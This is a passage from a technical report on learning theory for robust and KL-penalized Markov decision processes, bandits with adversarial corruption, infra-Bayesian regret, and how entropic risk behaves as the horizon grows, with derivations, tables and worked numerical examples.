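which is also the χ² divergence of the adversary's trajectory distribution from the nominal one. Since R lies between 0 and G_max, this ratio is at most (exp(βG_max) − 1)²/(4 exp(βG_max)), however many steps the episode has. Consider a task of 20 steps that pays 1 for success at the end and nothing before. At β = 1 the exponential factor in the bound is about 1.09, whereas replacing G_max with H would give about 485 million. The algorithm doesn't need to know G_max in advance.

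Essakine and Vernade tested their method on an eight-state MDP. A version of it that never stops had lower regret than several earlier algorithms at every β they tried, and its advantage grew with β. This agrees with the improved exponent, but results on one small problem can't establish a rate.

### States that matter only to the adversary

He et al. study online learning in robust MDPs. Their learner trains in the nominal environment, so it may have little experience of the states an adversary would send it to.

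The supremal visitation ratio C measures this difficulty. For a policy π, let d(s) be the probability of being in state s at step h under the nominal model, and let q(s) be the same probability under the adversary's best response to π. C is the largest value of q(s)/d(s) over all policies, steps and states. C equals 1 in an ordinary MDP.

Their algorithm, ORBIT, applies the robust Bellman equation to the estimated model, adds a bonus and plays the policy that looks best. The next table shows the part of each regret bound that grows with K, again without logarithms. In it, ρ is the radius of the ball and p is a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities in the nominal model.

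| Divergence | Penalized | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| KL | (1 + exp(βH)√S/β) H√(CSAK) | (1 + H√S/(ρp)) H√(CSAK) |
| Total variation | H²S√(CAK) | H²S√(CSAK) |
| χ² | (1 + βH) H²S√(CSAK) | (1 + √ρ) H²S√(CSAK) |

In the KL row, as with a simulator, the ball replaces the exponential factor with one that depends on rare transitions. In both columns, regret must grow at least as fast as √(CK) for some problems, so the dependence on C and K is the best possible, although other factors may be larger than necessary.

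He and colleagues present their penalized bounds as the first sublinear ones for online learning, but the entropic algorithm RSVI already had one for the KL penalty in 2020, because the KL-penalized and entropic objectives coincide. The theorems also assume that C is polynomial in H, S and A. With a KL penalty, regret is sublinear even without this assumption, because the trajectory ratio derived earlier limits C to at most exp(βH) over deterministic policies, and He and colleagues note that their upper bounds need only those policies.

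At this limit on C, √C equals exp(βH/2), the same exponential factor as in Essakine and Vernade's regret bound. ORBIT's bound multiplies √C by a further exp(βH)/β, so its total exponential factor can reach exp(3βH/2). In the numerical example, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.1 would take about 10¹² episodes under ORBIT's bound, compared with 2 million under Essakine and Vernade's. The problem itself doesn't require the extra factor, so it comes from the algorithm or its analysis.

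A KL adversary can't use transitions that have zero probability under the nominal model, so states that the learner could never visit in training can't affect a policy's penalized value. A total variation adversary can move probability to any state for a finite penalty, including those the learner could never visit in training, so C can be infinite unless the worst outcome is a fail state in which no decision matters.

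However, the adversary can make a rare state common for a surprisingly small penalty. Raising a probability from one in a million to one half gives a KL divergence of only about 6.2, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. At β = 1, the adversary would make this change if the rare state's value were about 14 lower than the alternative's. As with the disease outbreaks, the learner then has to know how to act in a state it hardly ever sees.

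With a penalty, the stakes limit how much the adversary can multiply a probability. For the one-in-a-billion disaster above, the multiplier is at most 148 under a penalty with β = 0.5, but nearly seven million under a KL ball of radius 0.1. Under the ball, the multiplier grows without limit as the disaster gets rarer. He and colleagues use a similar effect to construct constrained problems with A actions in which C is 2^(2A) and every algorithm has regret at least of order 2^A √K. Each problem contains a state that is exponentially rare in training but common in the worst case.

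Their experiments support the role of C but don't test the KL rates. In a problem with six states, ten actions and a total-variation ball, they made a critical state rarer in training but kept the number of episodes fixed. As C rose, the learned policy fell further behind the optimal one. In a second small problem, penalties and constraints produced similarly good policies, and all the robust policies did better than a non-robust one once the test environment differed enough from the nominal model. The robust policies also did better in most tests on Frozen Lake, a standard task in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. Training was faster with KL and total-variation penalties than with the corresponding constraints, because the penalized worst case has a closed form.

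## Do the guarantees hold when the adversary also generates the data?

Nominal-data regret assumes that the adversary does not affect the data, but an infra-Bayesian learner's adversary also determines what the learner observes. For credal sets, the learner can often still achieve regret of order √T. With a KL penalty, learning can fail even in a bandit with two arms and two hypotheses, unless we change how the adversary is penalized or what the learner observes.

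### Regret on a credal set

Appel and Kosoy let a learner interact with an environment for T rounds. In each round the learner takes an action a, sees an outcome o and computes its reward r(a,o), which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to every action. The environment may draw the outcome from any distribution in that set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The expected reward that M guarantees for action a is

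f_M(a) = min over Q in M(a) of E_Q[r(a,o)],

and the learner's regret on M is

Regret(T) = max over environments consistent with M of { T maxₐ f_M(a) − E[ Σₜ r(aₜ,oₜ) ] }.

The learner knows a class of hypotheses and needs low regret on all of them. Reinforcement learning fits this format if each round is a whole episode, the action is a policy, and the outcome is a trajectory.

The benchmark is a planner who knows M but can't predict what the environment will do within it. This is a modest standard. Suppose a hypothesis allows the risky arm to win with any probability from 0.6 to 0.9, and no other arm guarantees more than 0.6. A learner that averages 0.6 per round has no regret on this hypothesis, even if the risky arm wins 90% of the time.

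Appel and Kosoy object to the usual practice of drawing the training data from the centre of a ball because it requires an accurate simulator and still requires the learner to have a hypothesis that describes the simulator exactly. They mention one earlier work in which the learner interacts with the robust MDP itself, but in that work each set of transition probabilities is either a single distribution or already known to the learner.

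### Which classes of credal sets are learnable?

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret of order T^p or less on every hypothesis in it, for some p below 1. To find out which classes are learnable, they adapt the decision-estimation coefficient from the theory of ordinary models. It measures how much a learner can lose in a round without learning much from it.

We first need a distance between a prediction and a hypothesis. For two probability distributions, they use the Hellinger distance D, where

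D²(μ,ν) = ½ Σ ( √μ(o) − √ν(o) )².

For two credal sets Ψ and Φ, D(Ψ→Φ) is the largest distance from any member of Ψ to its nearest member of Φ. It is zero when Ψ lies inside Φ, because a world that is consistent with Φ could produce anything Ψ predicts. The distance isn't symmetric, since a broad hypothesis can account for a narrow prediction but not the reverse.

Let M̂ be the learner's current estimate of how the environment behaves, and let ε be a tolerance. The *fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient* is

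dec(ε, M̂) = min over p, max over w of { E[ max f_M − f_M̂(a) ], subject to E[ D²(M̂(a)→M(a)) ] ≤ ε² }.

The learner draws its action a from the distribution p. An opponent then puts weights w, totaling at most 1, on the hypotheses M. The opponent wants hypotheses that the resulting data would barely distinguish from the estimate M̂, but whose promised reward is much higher than the reward the learner's action seems to earn. This gap is the hypothesis's shortfall. The cutoff on distance is soft, hence the word "fuzzy". A hypothesis at squared distance 2ε² can still enter with weight ½, so half of its shortfall counts. The coefficient of the whole class is the largest value over all estimates M̂.

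Their algorithm chooses the minimizing p in every round. Its regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for errors in the estimates. Here ε² is the estimator's total squared error divided by T.

Estimation is harder here than in the ordinary case because an estimate can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees only that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the learner keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction never conflicts with the hypothesis, but the learner keeps expecting more reward than it gets. Appel and Kosoy solve this with an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions stray from that hypothesis, and a pessimistic bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors'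 total wealth never grows, which limits how often either kind of error can occur.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm has regret of order T^q for any q below 1. So if power-law estimation is possible, the coefficient determines whether power-law learning is possible, but not the best rate. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, the upper bound on regret is of order T^(3/4) and the lower bound is of order T^(1/2), ignoring estimation errors and logarithmic factors.

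### Rates for robust bandits and robust MDPs

Kosoy (2024) had already proved √T bounds in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* for bandits with infinitely many arms, where each hypothesis fixes certain linear features of the average outcome. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but they divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and the split may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies only the average total.

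Let d be the dimension of the space of hypotheses and w the number of linear equations that each one imposes. Kosoy's optimistic algorithm has regret of order

(R/σ) d² w^(5/6) √T,

up to logarithms and a term that barely grows with T. R resembles the condition number of a matrix, and σ measures how sharply the solutions of the equations cut through the boundary of the set of outcomes. Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor d² to d.

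The equations can't simply be replaced with inequalities. Kosoy constructs hypotheses that approach half-spaces, where a half-space requires the mean outcome to lie on one side of a plane. In D dimensions, the regret for these hypotheses can be of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 for D = 21. No exponent below 1 works for every dimension, even though a few numbers are enough to specify each hypothesis.

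In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak studied the computational side of the problem, assuming that the arms and the outcomes each fill a Euclidean ball and that the rewards and constraints are linear. Under these assumptions, their learner runs in polynomial time with regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and they show that no learner can improve on this dependence on T. The learner uses an ellipsoid to record which average outcomes past data support. If it considers only outcomes inside the ellipsoid, its regret grows at a rate of T^(2/3). It reaches √T by considering every outcome and adding a penalty for those that the data support poorly, so it stops playing a disappointing arm sooner. This penalty describes the learner's ignorance, and the hypotheses remain crisp. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, make it NP-hard.

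For robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain regret of order

H √(S³AT)

over T episodes, up to logarithms. They assume that the adversary has some way to keep the expected remaining reward at or below 1 from every point in the episode. The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), which owes one factor of H to the lack of this assumption. Leaving that factor aside, the newer bound is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A, or 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

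Their proof replaces each robust MDP with a simpler hypothesis. For each state and step, this hypothesis has one recommended action and guarantees only a lower bound on the expected value of a certain function of the next state plus the immediate reward. Any environment consistent with the original MDP is also consistent with the simpler hypothesis, and low regret on the simpler one implies low regret on the original, so the learner never has to find the full set of transition probabilities that the adversary can use. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate.

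### Adding the penalty to the regret

None of these theorems covers a KL penalty. If we dropped the offsets, any two entropic hypotheses with the same support would reduce to the same set of distributions, so no data could distinguish them.

The definition of regret therefore has to include the offsets. Since an entropic hypothesis lowers its guarantee by the adversary's penalty, the learner's reward plus the accumulated penalty should nearly reach the hypothesis's value:

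Regret(T) = max over adversaries of { T V* − E[ Σₜ rₜ + Σₜ KL(Qₜ||P(·|aₜ))/β ] }.

Here V* is the entropic value of the best action and Qₜ is the adversary's distribution in round t. If this regret is small, a learner in a world with total penalty B earns at least about TV* − B. A penalty that is zero on a credal set and infinite outside it recovers the crisp definition.

For K undiscounted episodes, this regret has an exact formula, which was worked out for this report. Assume that the learner and its policies are deterministic. Let Rₖ be the reward in episode k and V^πₖ the entropic value of the policy played there. By the chain rule, the penalties over all episodes add up to one divergence between distributions over complete records of the K episodes. Applying the Gibbs identity to the total reward gives

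Regret(K) = K V* + (1/β) log E_P[ exp(−β Σₖ Rₖ) ].

The adversary's best response to πₖ multiplies the nominal probability of each trajectory by exp(β(V^πₖ − Rₖ)). Each factor exp(−βRₖ) is therefore exp(−βV^πₖ) times the ratio of the tilted probability to the nominal one. These ratios turn the average under the nominal model into an average under the tilted model, so

Regret(K) = (1/β) log E_tilted[ exp( β Σₖ (V* − V^πₖ) ) ].

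The sum is the same total shortfall as in nominal-data regret. But here an adversary who responds optimally to each policy generates the data, and the exponential gives large shortfalls far more weight. By Jensen's inequality, this regret is at least the average total shortfall under the tilted model. For a learner that randomizes, the right-hand side is only an upper bound, because it also allows the adversary to bias the learner's random choices.

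A standard high-probability bound doesn't control this quantity. It limits the total shortfall with probability 1−δ under the nominal model, and tilting can make the event where the bound fails much more likely. Even a bound that held under the tilted model would not be enough. If the shortfall is Δ per episode when the bound fails, that event adds δ exp(βΔK) to the average, so δ has to be about exp(−βΔK) to keep this term bounded. Regret bounds usually contain a factor such as √(K log(1/δ)), which becomes proportional to K when δ is that small.

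For example, take β = 1 and the safe and risky arms from before, but let the risky arm's nominal chance of winning be 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other. A simple learner plays the risky arm 20 times, then commits to it if it won at least ten times and to the safe arm otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's nominal-data regret is below 0.001 under the 0.9 hypothesis and about 8.7 under the 0.1 hypothesis.

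Under the 0.9 hypothesis, the nominal chance of committing to the safe arm is about 7 in 10 million. The tilted model lowers the chance of winning to 0.768, which raises the chance of this mistake to about 1 in 480. After this mistake, the learner loses 0.341 in value in each of the remaining 980 rounds. The formula gives a regret of about 0.341 × 980 + log(1/480), or 328. The adversary makes the other arm look bad for 20 rounds and incurs no further penalty, because the learner never plays that arm again.

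### Two arms that no learner can handle

The following counterexample, also constructed for this report, shows that every learner, even one that keeps checking the risky arm, has regret proportional to T on at least one of the two hypotheses.

Suppose the 0.9 hypothesis is true, but the adversary makes the risky arm win with probability 0.1. The penalty for each play of that arm is

KL(0.1||0.9) = 0.8 log 9 ≈ 1.758,

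and there is no penalty when the learner plays the safe arm. Now suppose instead that the 0.1 hypothesis is true and the adversary leaves the nominal model alone. The learner sees exactly the same kind of data in both worlds, so it plays the risky arm the same number of times on average. Call this number n.

| | 0.9 hypothesis, adversary imitates 0.1 | 0.1 hypothesis, adversary does nothing |
|---|---|---|
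| Benchmark per round | 0.841 | 0.5 |
| Reward plus penalty, safe arm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward plus penalty, risky arm | 0.1 + 1.758 | 0.1 |
| Regret | 0.341T − 1.358n | 0.4n |

A learner that rarely plays the risky arm has high regret in the first world, and one that plays it often has high regret in the second. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when n is about 0.194T, where both are about 0.078T. The argument also covers learners that randomize, since it uses only the average number of plays.

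In the first world, playing the risky arm would be good for the learner's regret, because each play adds 1.858 to the total. But the learner sees only the reward of 0.1 and can't tell whether it comes with a penalty.

In general, let G be the amount by which the risky arm's value exceeds the safe arm's under the first hypothesis, L the average loss per risky play under the second, and c the penalty for imitation. If G is at most c, the larger regret is at least T × GL/c, which in this example is 0.341 × 0.4/1.758 ≈ 0.078 per round. The difficulty comes from positive, finite penalties, which crisp hypotheses don't have. If a credal set excludes a winning chance of 0.1, c is infinite and the bound vanishes. If the set includes it, c is zero, but the risky arm then guarantees at most 0.1 and has no advantage over the safe arm.

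### How corrupted bandits count the damage

Research on bandits with tampered rewards has met a similar problem. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, consider rewards that mostly follow fixed distributions but that an adversary sometimes alters, as when bots click on advertisements. They measure the adversary's total corruption by

C = Σₜ maxₐ | altered reward of arm a − original reward of arm a |.

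The largest change in each round counts, even if it affects an arm that the learner doesn't play. The adversary knows the probability that the learner will play each arm, but not which arm the learner will play. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) likewise requires the corruption in a round to be independent of the learner's choice in that round.

Randomization protects the learner under these rules. Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm runs several procedures in parallel and selects the more cautious ones less often. A procedure that runs in one round out of a hundred receives only about a hundredth of the corruption. The regret grows linearly with C, and the learner doesn't need to know C in advance.

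*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary that sees which arm the learner has played before altering that arm's reward. Only the change to that arm counts against the adversary's budget. To hide the best arm, the adversary lowers its reward whenever the learner plays it. Against some algorithms, this requires a total change of only order log T, whereas an adversary that must act before the learner chooses has to alter the best arm's reward in all T rounds.

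Wang and colleagues state that if an algorithm has regret R without attacks, an attack of order R can make its regret linear. The counterexample works the same way. A learner with regret R on the 0.1 hypothesis plays the risky arm at most R/0.4 times, so under the 0.9 hypothesis the adversary can deceive it at a total penalty of at most about 4.4R.

Robust algorithms exist for attacks of limited size. With A arms and an unknown attack budget C, Wang and colleagues achieve regret of order √(AT) + AC², up to logarithmic factors. For an entropic hypothesis, the lost reward may exceed the accumulated penalty only by an amount that grows more slowly than T. This regret bound wouldn't be enough, because an attack with a budget of order √T can cause a loss of order T.

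### Charging for every arm

The contrast between attacks and corruption suggests a first repair, worked out for this report. In each round, the adversary chooses a distribution for every arm before the learner draws an arm, and it is penalized for its deviations on all the arms. An adversary that imitates a winning chance of 0.1 then incurs a penalty of 1.758 in every round, even when the learner plays safe.

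Standard algorithms for adversarial bandits now suffice. One of them, Exp3, chooses arms at random and shifts probability towards those that have given high rewards, correcting for how often it tries each one. For any fixed arm, Exp3's expected total reward is at most order √(AT log A) below what that arm would have given against the same adversary, however the rewards arise.

Let a* be the best arm under the true hypothesis and Qₜ(a) the adversary's distribution for arm a. Adding the penalties to both sides of the Exp3 guarantee gives

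E[ Σₜ rₜ + Σₜ Σₐ KL(Qₜ(a)||P(a))/β ] ≥ E[ Σₜ ( E_{Qₜ(a\*)}[r] + KL(Qₜ(a\*)||P(a\*))/β ) ] − O(√(AT log A)).

We can drop every penalty on the right except the one for a*, because the others can't be negative. By the Gibbs identity, each term in the remaining sum is at least V*, so the regret is of order √(AT log A). This step fails under the original rules because deviations on a* incur a penalty only in the rounds when the learner plays a*.

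The repair weakens the guarantee. A learner can now collect little reward and still have low regret because the adversary has changed arms that the learner never tried. This makes sense if B is meant to measure how far the world's response to every possible action departs from the nominal model, but it is harder to defend if only the departures that the learner encounters should count.

Penalizing changes to every arm also makes randomization more valuable. Suppose there are two independent copies of the risky arm, each with a nominal winning chance of 0.9. If the learner plays each with probability ½, a given change to one arm removes half as much expected reward but incurs the same penalty. At β = 1, this mixture is worth 0.874, compared with 0.841 for always playing one arm. Exp3 also achieves this higher benchmark, since a learner that does nearly as well as each fixed arm does nearly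 as well as any fixed mixture of them.

### Paying the penalty to the learner

The second repair keeps the original charging rule but turns the penalty into a reward the learner can see. When the adversary deviates on the arm the learner plays, the learner receives a reward whose average is at least the penalty. The outcome of a round is now a pair (y, c), where y is the ordinary outcome and c is this reward.

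The hypothesis then becomes crisp on this larger outcome space. For each arm a, its credal set contains every distribution of pairs such that

0 ≤ c ≤ C and E[c] ≥ KL(Q||P(·|a))/β,

where Q is the distribution of y and C is a cap at least as high as any penalty that can occur. The set is convex because the KL divergence is convex in Q and the average payment is linear. It is closed because the divergence can't jump upwards in a limit. The lowest expected value of r + c in this set is the lowest value of E_Q[r] + KL(Q||P)/β, so every arm keeps its entropic value.

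Kosoy and Pathak note that finite-armed bandits with credal sets reduce to adversarial bandits. Running Exp3 on r + c gives regret of order (1 + C)√(AT log A). In the counterexample, C is log 10 ≈ 2.303, so the bound is about 3.3 times as large as for rewards between 0 and 1. If the adversary under the 0.9 hypothesis imitates 0.1, the learner now receives 1.858 per risky play on average, so it has good reason to continue. A long run of losses without payments would rule out the 0.9 hypothesis, which no data could do before.

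*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) mentions the related option of measuring regret in the corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues do this because their learner keeps the corrupted reward, while Wang and colleagues measure regret in the original rewards.

The repair works only if someone actually compensates the planner when the environment departs from the nominal model. A contract can require such payments for departures from an agreed standard, but in most applications the penalty exists only in the planner's calculation. If a drought makes tigers more vulnerable than the nominal model predicts, for example, the conservation group receives no compensation for the difference.

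### From arms to policies

Both repairs extend to MDPs in principle if each deterministic policy becomes an arm, but there may be A^(SH) such policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states S and the episode length H. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about a million policies, and the √T bound increases by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A better algorithm can't, in general, remove this drawback with the same argument. Exp3's regret is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight, a stronger standard than the maximin value. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust MDPs in which any learner's regret by the stronger standard is exponential in the horizon. Their definition avoids this result because it requires only the value that the hypothesis guarantees.

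With visible payments, we can use their theorem directly. The following argument is this report's own. Their robust MDPs let the adversary choose the reward and the next state together, so a payment can be part of the reward. For each state, action and step, take the credal set in which the average payment is at least KL(Q||P)/β, and cap payments at H. The cap doesn't change any values, because an adversary that responds optimally never incurs a penalty larger than the reduction it causes in the agent's future reward. Dividing all rewards by H + 1 puts them between 0 and 1. An adversary that keeps to the nominal model and pays nothing then holds the remaining reward below 1, as the theorem requires. In the original units, the regret is of order

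H² √(S³AT),

up to logarithms, for adversaries whose penalty at any step stays within the cap.

This bound has no factor that grows exponentially with βH, whereas regret with nominal data must include a factor of exp(βH/2) in the worst case. In the hard instances for nominal data, a learner must estimate the probability of failures that it almost never sees. Here the benchmark is a cautious value, but the learner collects actual rewards and payments. Even a learner that ignores failures earns more than the cautious value if the adversary leaves them rare, and when the adversary makes them common, the learner sees them and can respond.

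The learner for this problem is computationally inefficient because Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is. Their theorem can't be applied to the first repair in the same way, because a penalty on state-action pairs that the learner never visits doesn't appear in its trajectory and so can't be part of the reward. The adversary may also change the transition probabilities in every episode, which is the setting of the exponential lower bound. The extra penalties might rule out the hardest cases, but proving this would require an argument that doesn't compare the learner with the best policy in hindsight.

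## What happens as the horizon grows?

In the two-arm counterexample, every learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The infra-Bayesian standard for long-lived agents is that average regret vanishes as the agent cares about an ever longer future. Whether KL-penalized hypotheses can meet this standard depends on how the penalty changes with the horizon.

### Learnability for long-lived agents

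Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the agent's utility be the normalized return

U_γ = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ rₜ.

This is a weighted average of the rewards, so it also lies between 0 and 1. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

A hypothesis assigns every policy an infradistribution over infinite histories. A policy's regret on a hypothesis is the highest value of U_γ that any policy gets under the hypothesis, minus the value that this policy gets. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies, with one policy for each γ, has regret that tends to 0 on every hypothesis in the class as γ tends to 1. The policy may depend on γ, so an agent with a longer future can explore for longer, but it can't depend on which hypothesis is true. The regret may tend to 0 at any rate.

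Introductions to the theory usually state the definition only for credal sets. The original definition uses sets of measures with offsets, so it also covers non-crisp hypotheses. But it requires a common upper limit on the offsets of the minimal points, and KL penalties on infinite histories have no such limit. An argument made for this report shows that we can meet this requirement by dropping all measure-offset pairs with an offset above 1. Since U_γ never exceeds 1, an adversary would do better to keep the nominal model than to choose such a pair.

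Learnability rules out some traps. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors, and the left door leads to permanent ruin under one hypothesis while the right door does under another. No policy has low regret under both hypotheses, so a class that contains both is not learnable. If a countable class is learnable, then any policy family that is optimal for a prior giving every hypothesis nonzero weight also learns the class.

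### A discounted penalty

The definition keeps each hypothesis fixed while γ changes. The penalized robust MDP of Zhang and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern, because it discounts the penalty along with the reward. Multiplying its objective by 1−γ gives, for each policy,

min over Q of E_Q[ U_γ + ((1−γ)/β) Σₜ γ^(t+1) KLₜ ],

where KLₜ is the divergence at step t. The offset of a given distribution over histories therefore depends on γ, so each discount factor has its own hypothesis.

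Crisp hypotheses avoid this problem because we can move γ inside or outside a crisp expectation without changing the result, so one credal set works for every γ. Moving γ inside an entropic value, by contrast, changes the risk aversion. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, use the same property to explain why discounting behaves so differently in risk-neutral and risk-sensitive problems.

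Because of discounting, a longer horizon reduces the adversary's penalty for an isolated deviation to almost zero but doesn't reduce the penalty for a lasting one. At β = 1, a divergence of 1 at the first step alone adds a penalty of 0.09 to the normalized value when γ = 0.9, but only 0.0099 when γ = 0.99. The same divergence at every step adds 0.9 and 0.99, respectively.

We could instead apply a single undiscounted penalty, KL(Q||P)/β, to the distribution over whole histories. At β = 1, an isolated divergence of 1 then adds a penalty of 1 regardless of the horizon, while a lasting divergence adds an infinite penalty.

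### Scaling β with the horizon

Let v = (1−γ)V be the normalized value of a state. The entropic Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = maxₐ [ (1−γ) r(s,a) − (γ/β′) log E_P[exp(−β′v(s′))] ], with β′ = β/(1−γ).

On the normalized scale, a fixed β of 1 therefore acts as a risk aversion of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Making β proportional to 1−γ keeps β′ constant.

The next table, calculated for this report, compares these choices on two problems. In the first, the agent plays the risky arm forever, winning 1 with probability 0.9 each time. In the second, a single draw at the start gives the agent nothing forever with probability 1 in 1,000, and otherwise 1 at every step. The ordinary expected values are 0.9 and 0.999. The last column gives the largest factor by which the adversary could change the odds of two outcomes in any problem with rewards between 0 and 1.

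| Penalty | γ | Risky arm forever | One draw for life | Largest change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, β = 1 | 0.9 | 0.841 | 0.686 | 22,026 |
| Discounted, β = 1 | 0.99 | 0.841 | 0.069 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| Discounted, β = 10(1−γ) | 0.99 | 0.895 | 0.686 | 22,026 |
| Whole history, β = 10 | 0.9 | 0.871 | 0.686 | 22,026 |
| Whole history, β = 10 | 0.99 | 0.898 | 0.686 | 22,026 |

With a fixed β and a discounted penalty, the agent is equally cautious about the repeated gamble at every horizon. In the second problem, however, the one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin dominates the value as the horizon grows. The value is about (1−γ) log(1000)/β, which tends to zero, the worst possible value, as γ approaches 1.

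The number of samples needed in the worst case also grows exponentially with the horizon, 1/(1−γ). The simulator bounds of Bahrami and colleagues grow in proportion to exp(β/(1−γ)), but their matching lower bound is for small errors in the unnormalized value. For a fixed normalized error of 0.1, this report uses its own argument. Suppose one draw for life never brings ruin and another brings it with probability exp(−0.75β/(1−γ)). Their normalized values are 1 and about 0.75, so the learner has to tell them apart. That takes on the order of exp(0.75β/(1−γ)) queries, because with far fewer the learner would probably never see ruin. At β = 1, this is about 1,800 queries for γ = 0.9 and 3.7 × 10³² for γ = 0.99.

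Making β proportional to 1−γ keeps the exponential factor constant, at 22,026 for β = 10(1−γ) and 2.7 for β = 1−γ. Choosing β of order 1/H in episodic problems, as recommended, has the same effect. But the adversary then has little influence on the repeated gamble. At γ = 0.99, it lowers the chance of a win only to 0.891, compared with 0.768 at β = 1.

Hoeffding's lemma gives a general bound on the adversary's effect. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest optimal state values, before normalization and under the ordinary expectation. Replacing the expectation with the entropic value changes each step's value, and the normalized optimal value, by at most βD²/8. If the agent can recover from any bad transition within a limited time, D stays bounded as γ tends to 1, so the adversary's effect vanishes when β is proportional to 1−γ. If a transition can be permanent, D can grow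 like 1/(1−γ), and the effect can persist, as it does in the draw for life.

### The average-reward limit

If β stays fixed and mistakes can be undone, the discounted problem approaches one with an average-reward objective:

λ = lim (1/n) × ( −(1/β) log E_P[exp(−β(r₀ + … + rₙ₋₁))] ), as n goes to infinity.

Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell optimality and policy stability for long-run risk sensitive stochastic control*, study this objective for finite MDPs. Its Bellman equation is

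λ + w(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) − (1/β) log E_P[exp(−βw(s′))] ],

where w(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. By the Gibbs identity, the adversary here minimizes the long-run average of the reward plus KL/β, so lasting deviations again have a finite price.

Bäuerle and colleagues make two mixing assumptions. First, the next-state distributions for any two state-action pairs overlap by at least some fixed amount. Second, for some fixed N and K, under any policy that depends only on the date and the current state, the starting state changes the probability of being in a given state after N steps by at most a factor of K. Under these assumptions, the equation has a solution that is unique up to adding a constant to w, and some stationary policy is optimal. For a fixed policy, λ is −(1/β) times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries P(s′|s) exp(−βr(s)).

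An example constructed for this report shows why mixing matters. A machine earns nothing while it is starting up. At each step it has a probability of ½ of starting to run, after which it earns 1 per step forever. Its ordinary long-run average is 1 from either state. At β = 1, the matrix has eigenvalues 0.5 for starting up and 0.368 for running. The entropic average from the first state is log 2 ≈ 0.693, because the adversary can keep the machine from running for a penalty of 0.693 per step, and doing so takes 1 per step from the agent. From the running state the average is still 1. If β is below log 2, the penalty for keeping the machine idle exceeds 1 per step, and both averages are 1. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) also describes how the optimal average can depend on the starting state when risk aversion is too high.

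In ordinary MDPs, the normalized discounted value tends to the long-run average as γ tends to 1. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that this fails for the entropic value of the discounted sum of rewards. With the repeated risky arm, discounting reduces the agent's risk aversion at date t to βγᵗ, so the normalized value is an average of entropic values at every risk aversion from β down to 0. At β = 1 it tends to about 0.873 instead of 0.841.

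The recursive objective keeps β constant at every date, and the following derivation, worked out for this report, shows that it does have the simple limit under mixing. Pick a reference state s₀, let λ_γ = (1−γ)V(s₀), and let w_γ(s) = V(s) − V(s₀). Since the entropic value is C-additive, the constant V(s₀) comes out of it, and the discounted Bellman equation becomes

λ_γ + w_γ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) − (γ/β) log E_P[exp(−βw_γ(s′))] ].

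If w_γ stays bounded as γ tends to 1, any limit of λ_γ and w_γ solves the average-reward equation. Only one value of λ satisfies that equation, so λ_γ must converge to that value.

We still need to bound w_γ. For the discounted sum, a result of Bäuerle and colleagues implies that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of any two starting states differ by at most N + (log K)/β for every discount factor. A similar argument works for the recursive objective when N = 1. The immediate rewards in two states differ by at most 1. Changing the state and action changes the probability of each next state by at most a factor of K, which changes the entropic value of the future by at most (log K)/β. The values of the two states therefore differ by at most 1 + (log K)/β.

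This bound matters for learning because, as shown earlier for simulators, the difference between the highest and lowest optimal values can replace 1/(1−γ) in the exponent. The exponential factor is then at most K exp(β), whatever the horizon. Estimating normalized values to within an error of e takes about

K exp(β) / (e²β²)

queries per state-action pair, up to constants and logarithms. For K = 10, β = 1 and e = 0.1, this is about 2,700 queries at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. Finding a good policy takes about S times as many by this method, because the learner has to estimate the values of all stationary policies at once. The bound on the differences holds for each of them.

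In problems that mix well, a fixed β therefore gives lasting robustness with a bounded sampling requirement when the data come from the nominal model. But K can be large. It is at least 900 if a working machine breaks with probability 0.001 and a broken one stays broken with probability 0.9, and it is infinite if the damage is permanent.

Published bounds for learning under entropic risk use measures of difficulty such as the largest total reward in an episode or, in *Cascaded Gaps*, the margin by which the best action beats the others. None seems to use the spread of the entropic value function.

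Bäuerle and colleagues also study how the optimal policy changes with β in the average-reward problem. Each stationary policy is optimal on a closed set of risk parameters, made up of at most countably many closed intervals. For every small enough β, some policy that is optimal for a risk-neutral agent is also optimal for the risk-averse one, so the adversary no longer affects what the agent does.

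### One penalty for the whole history

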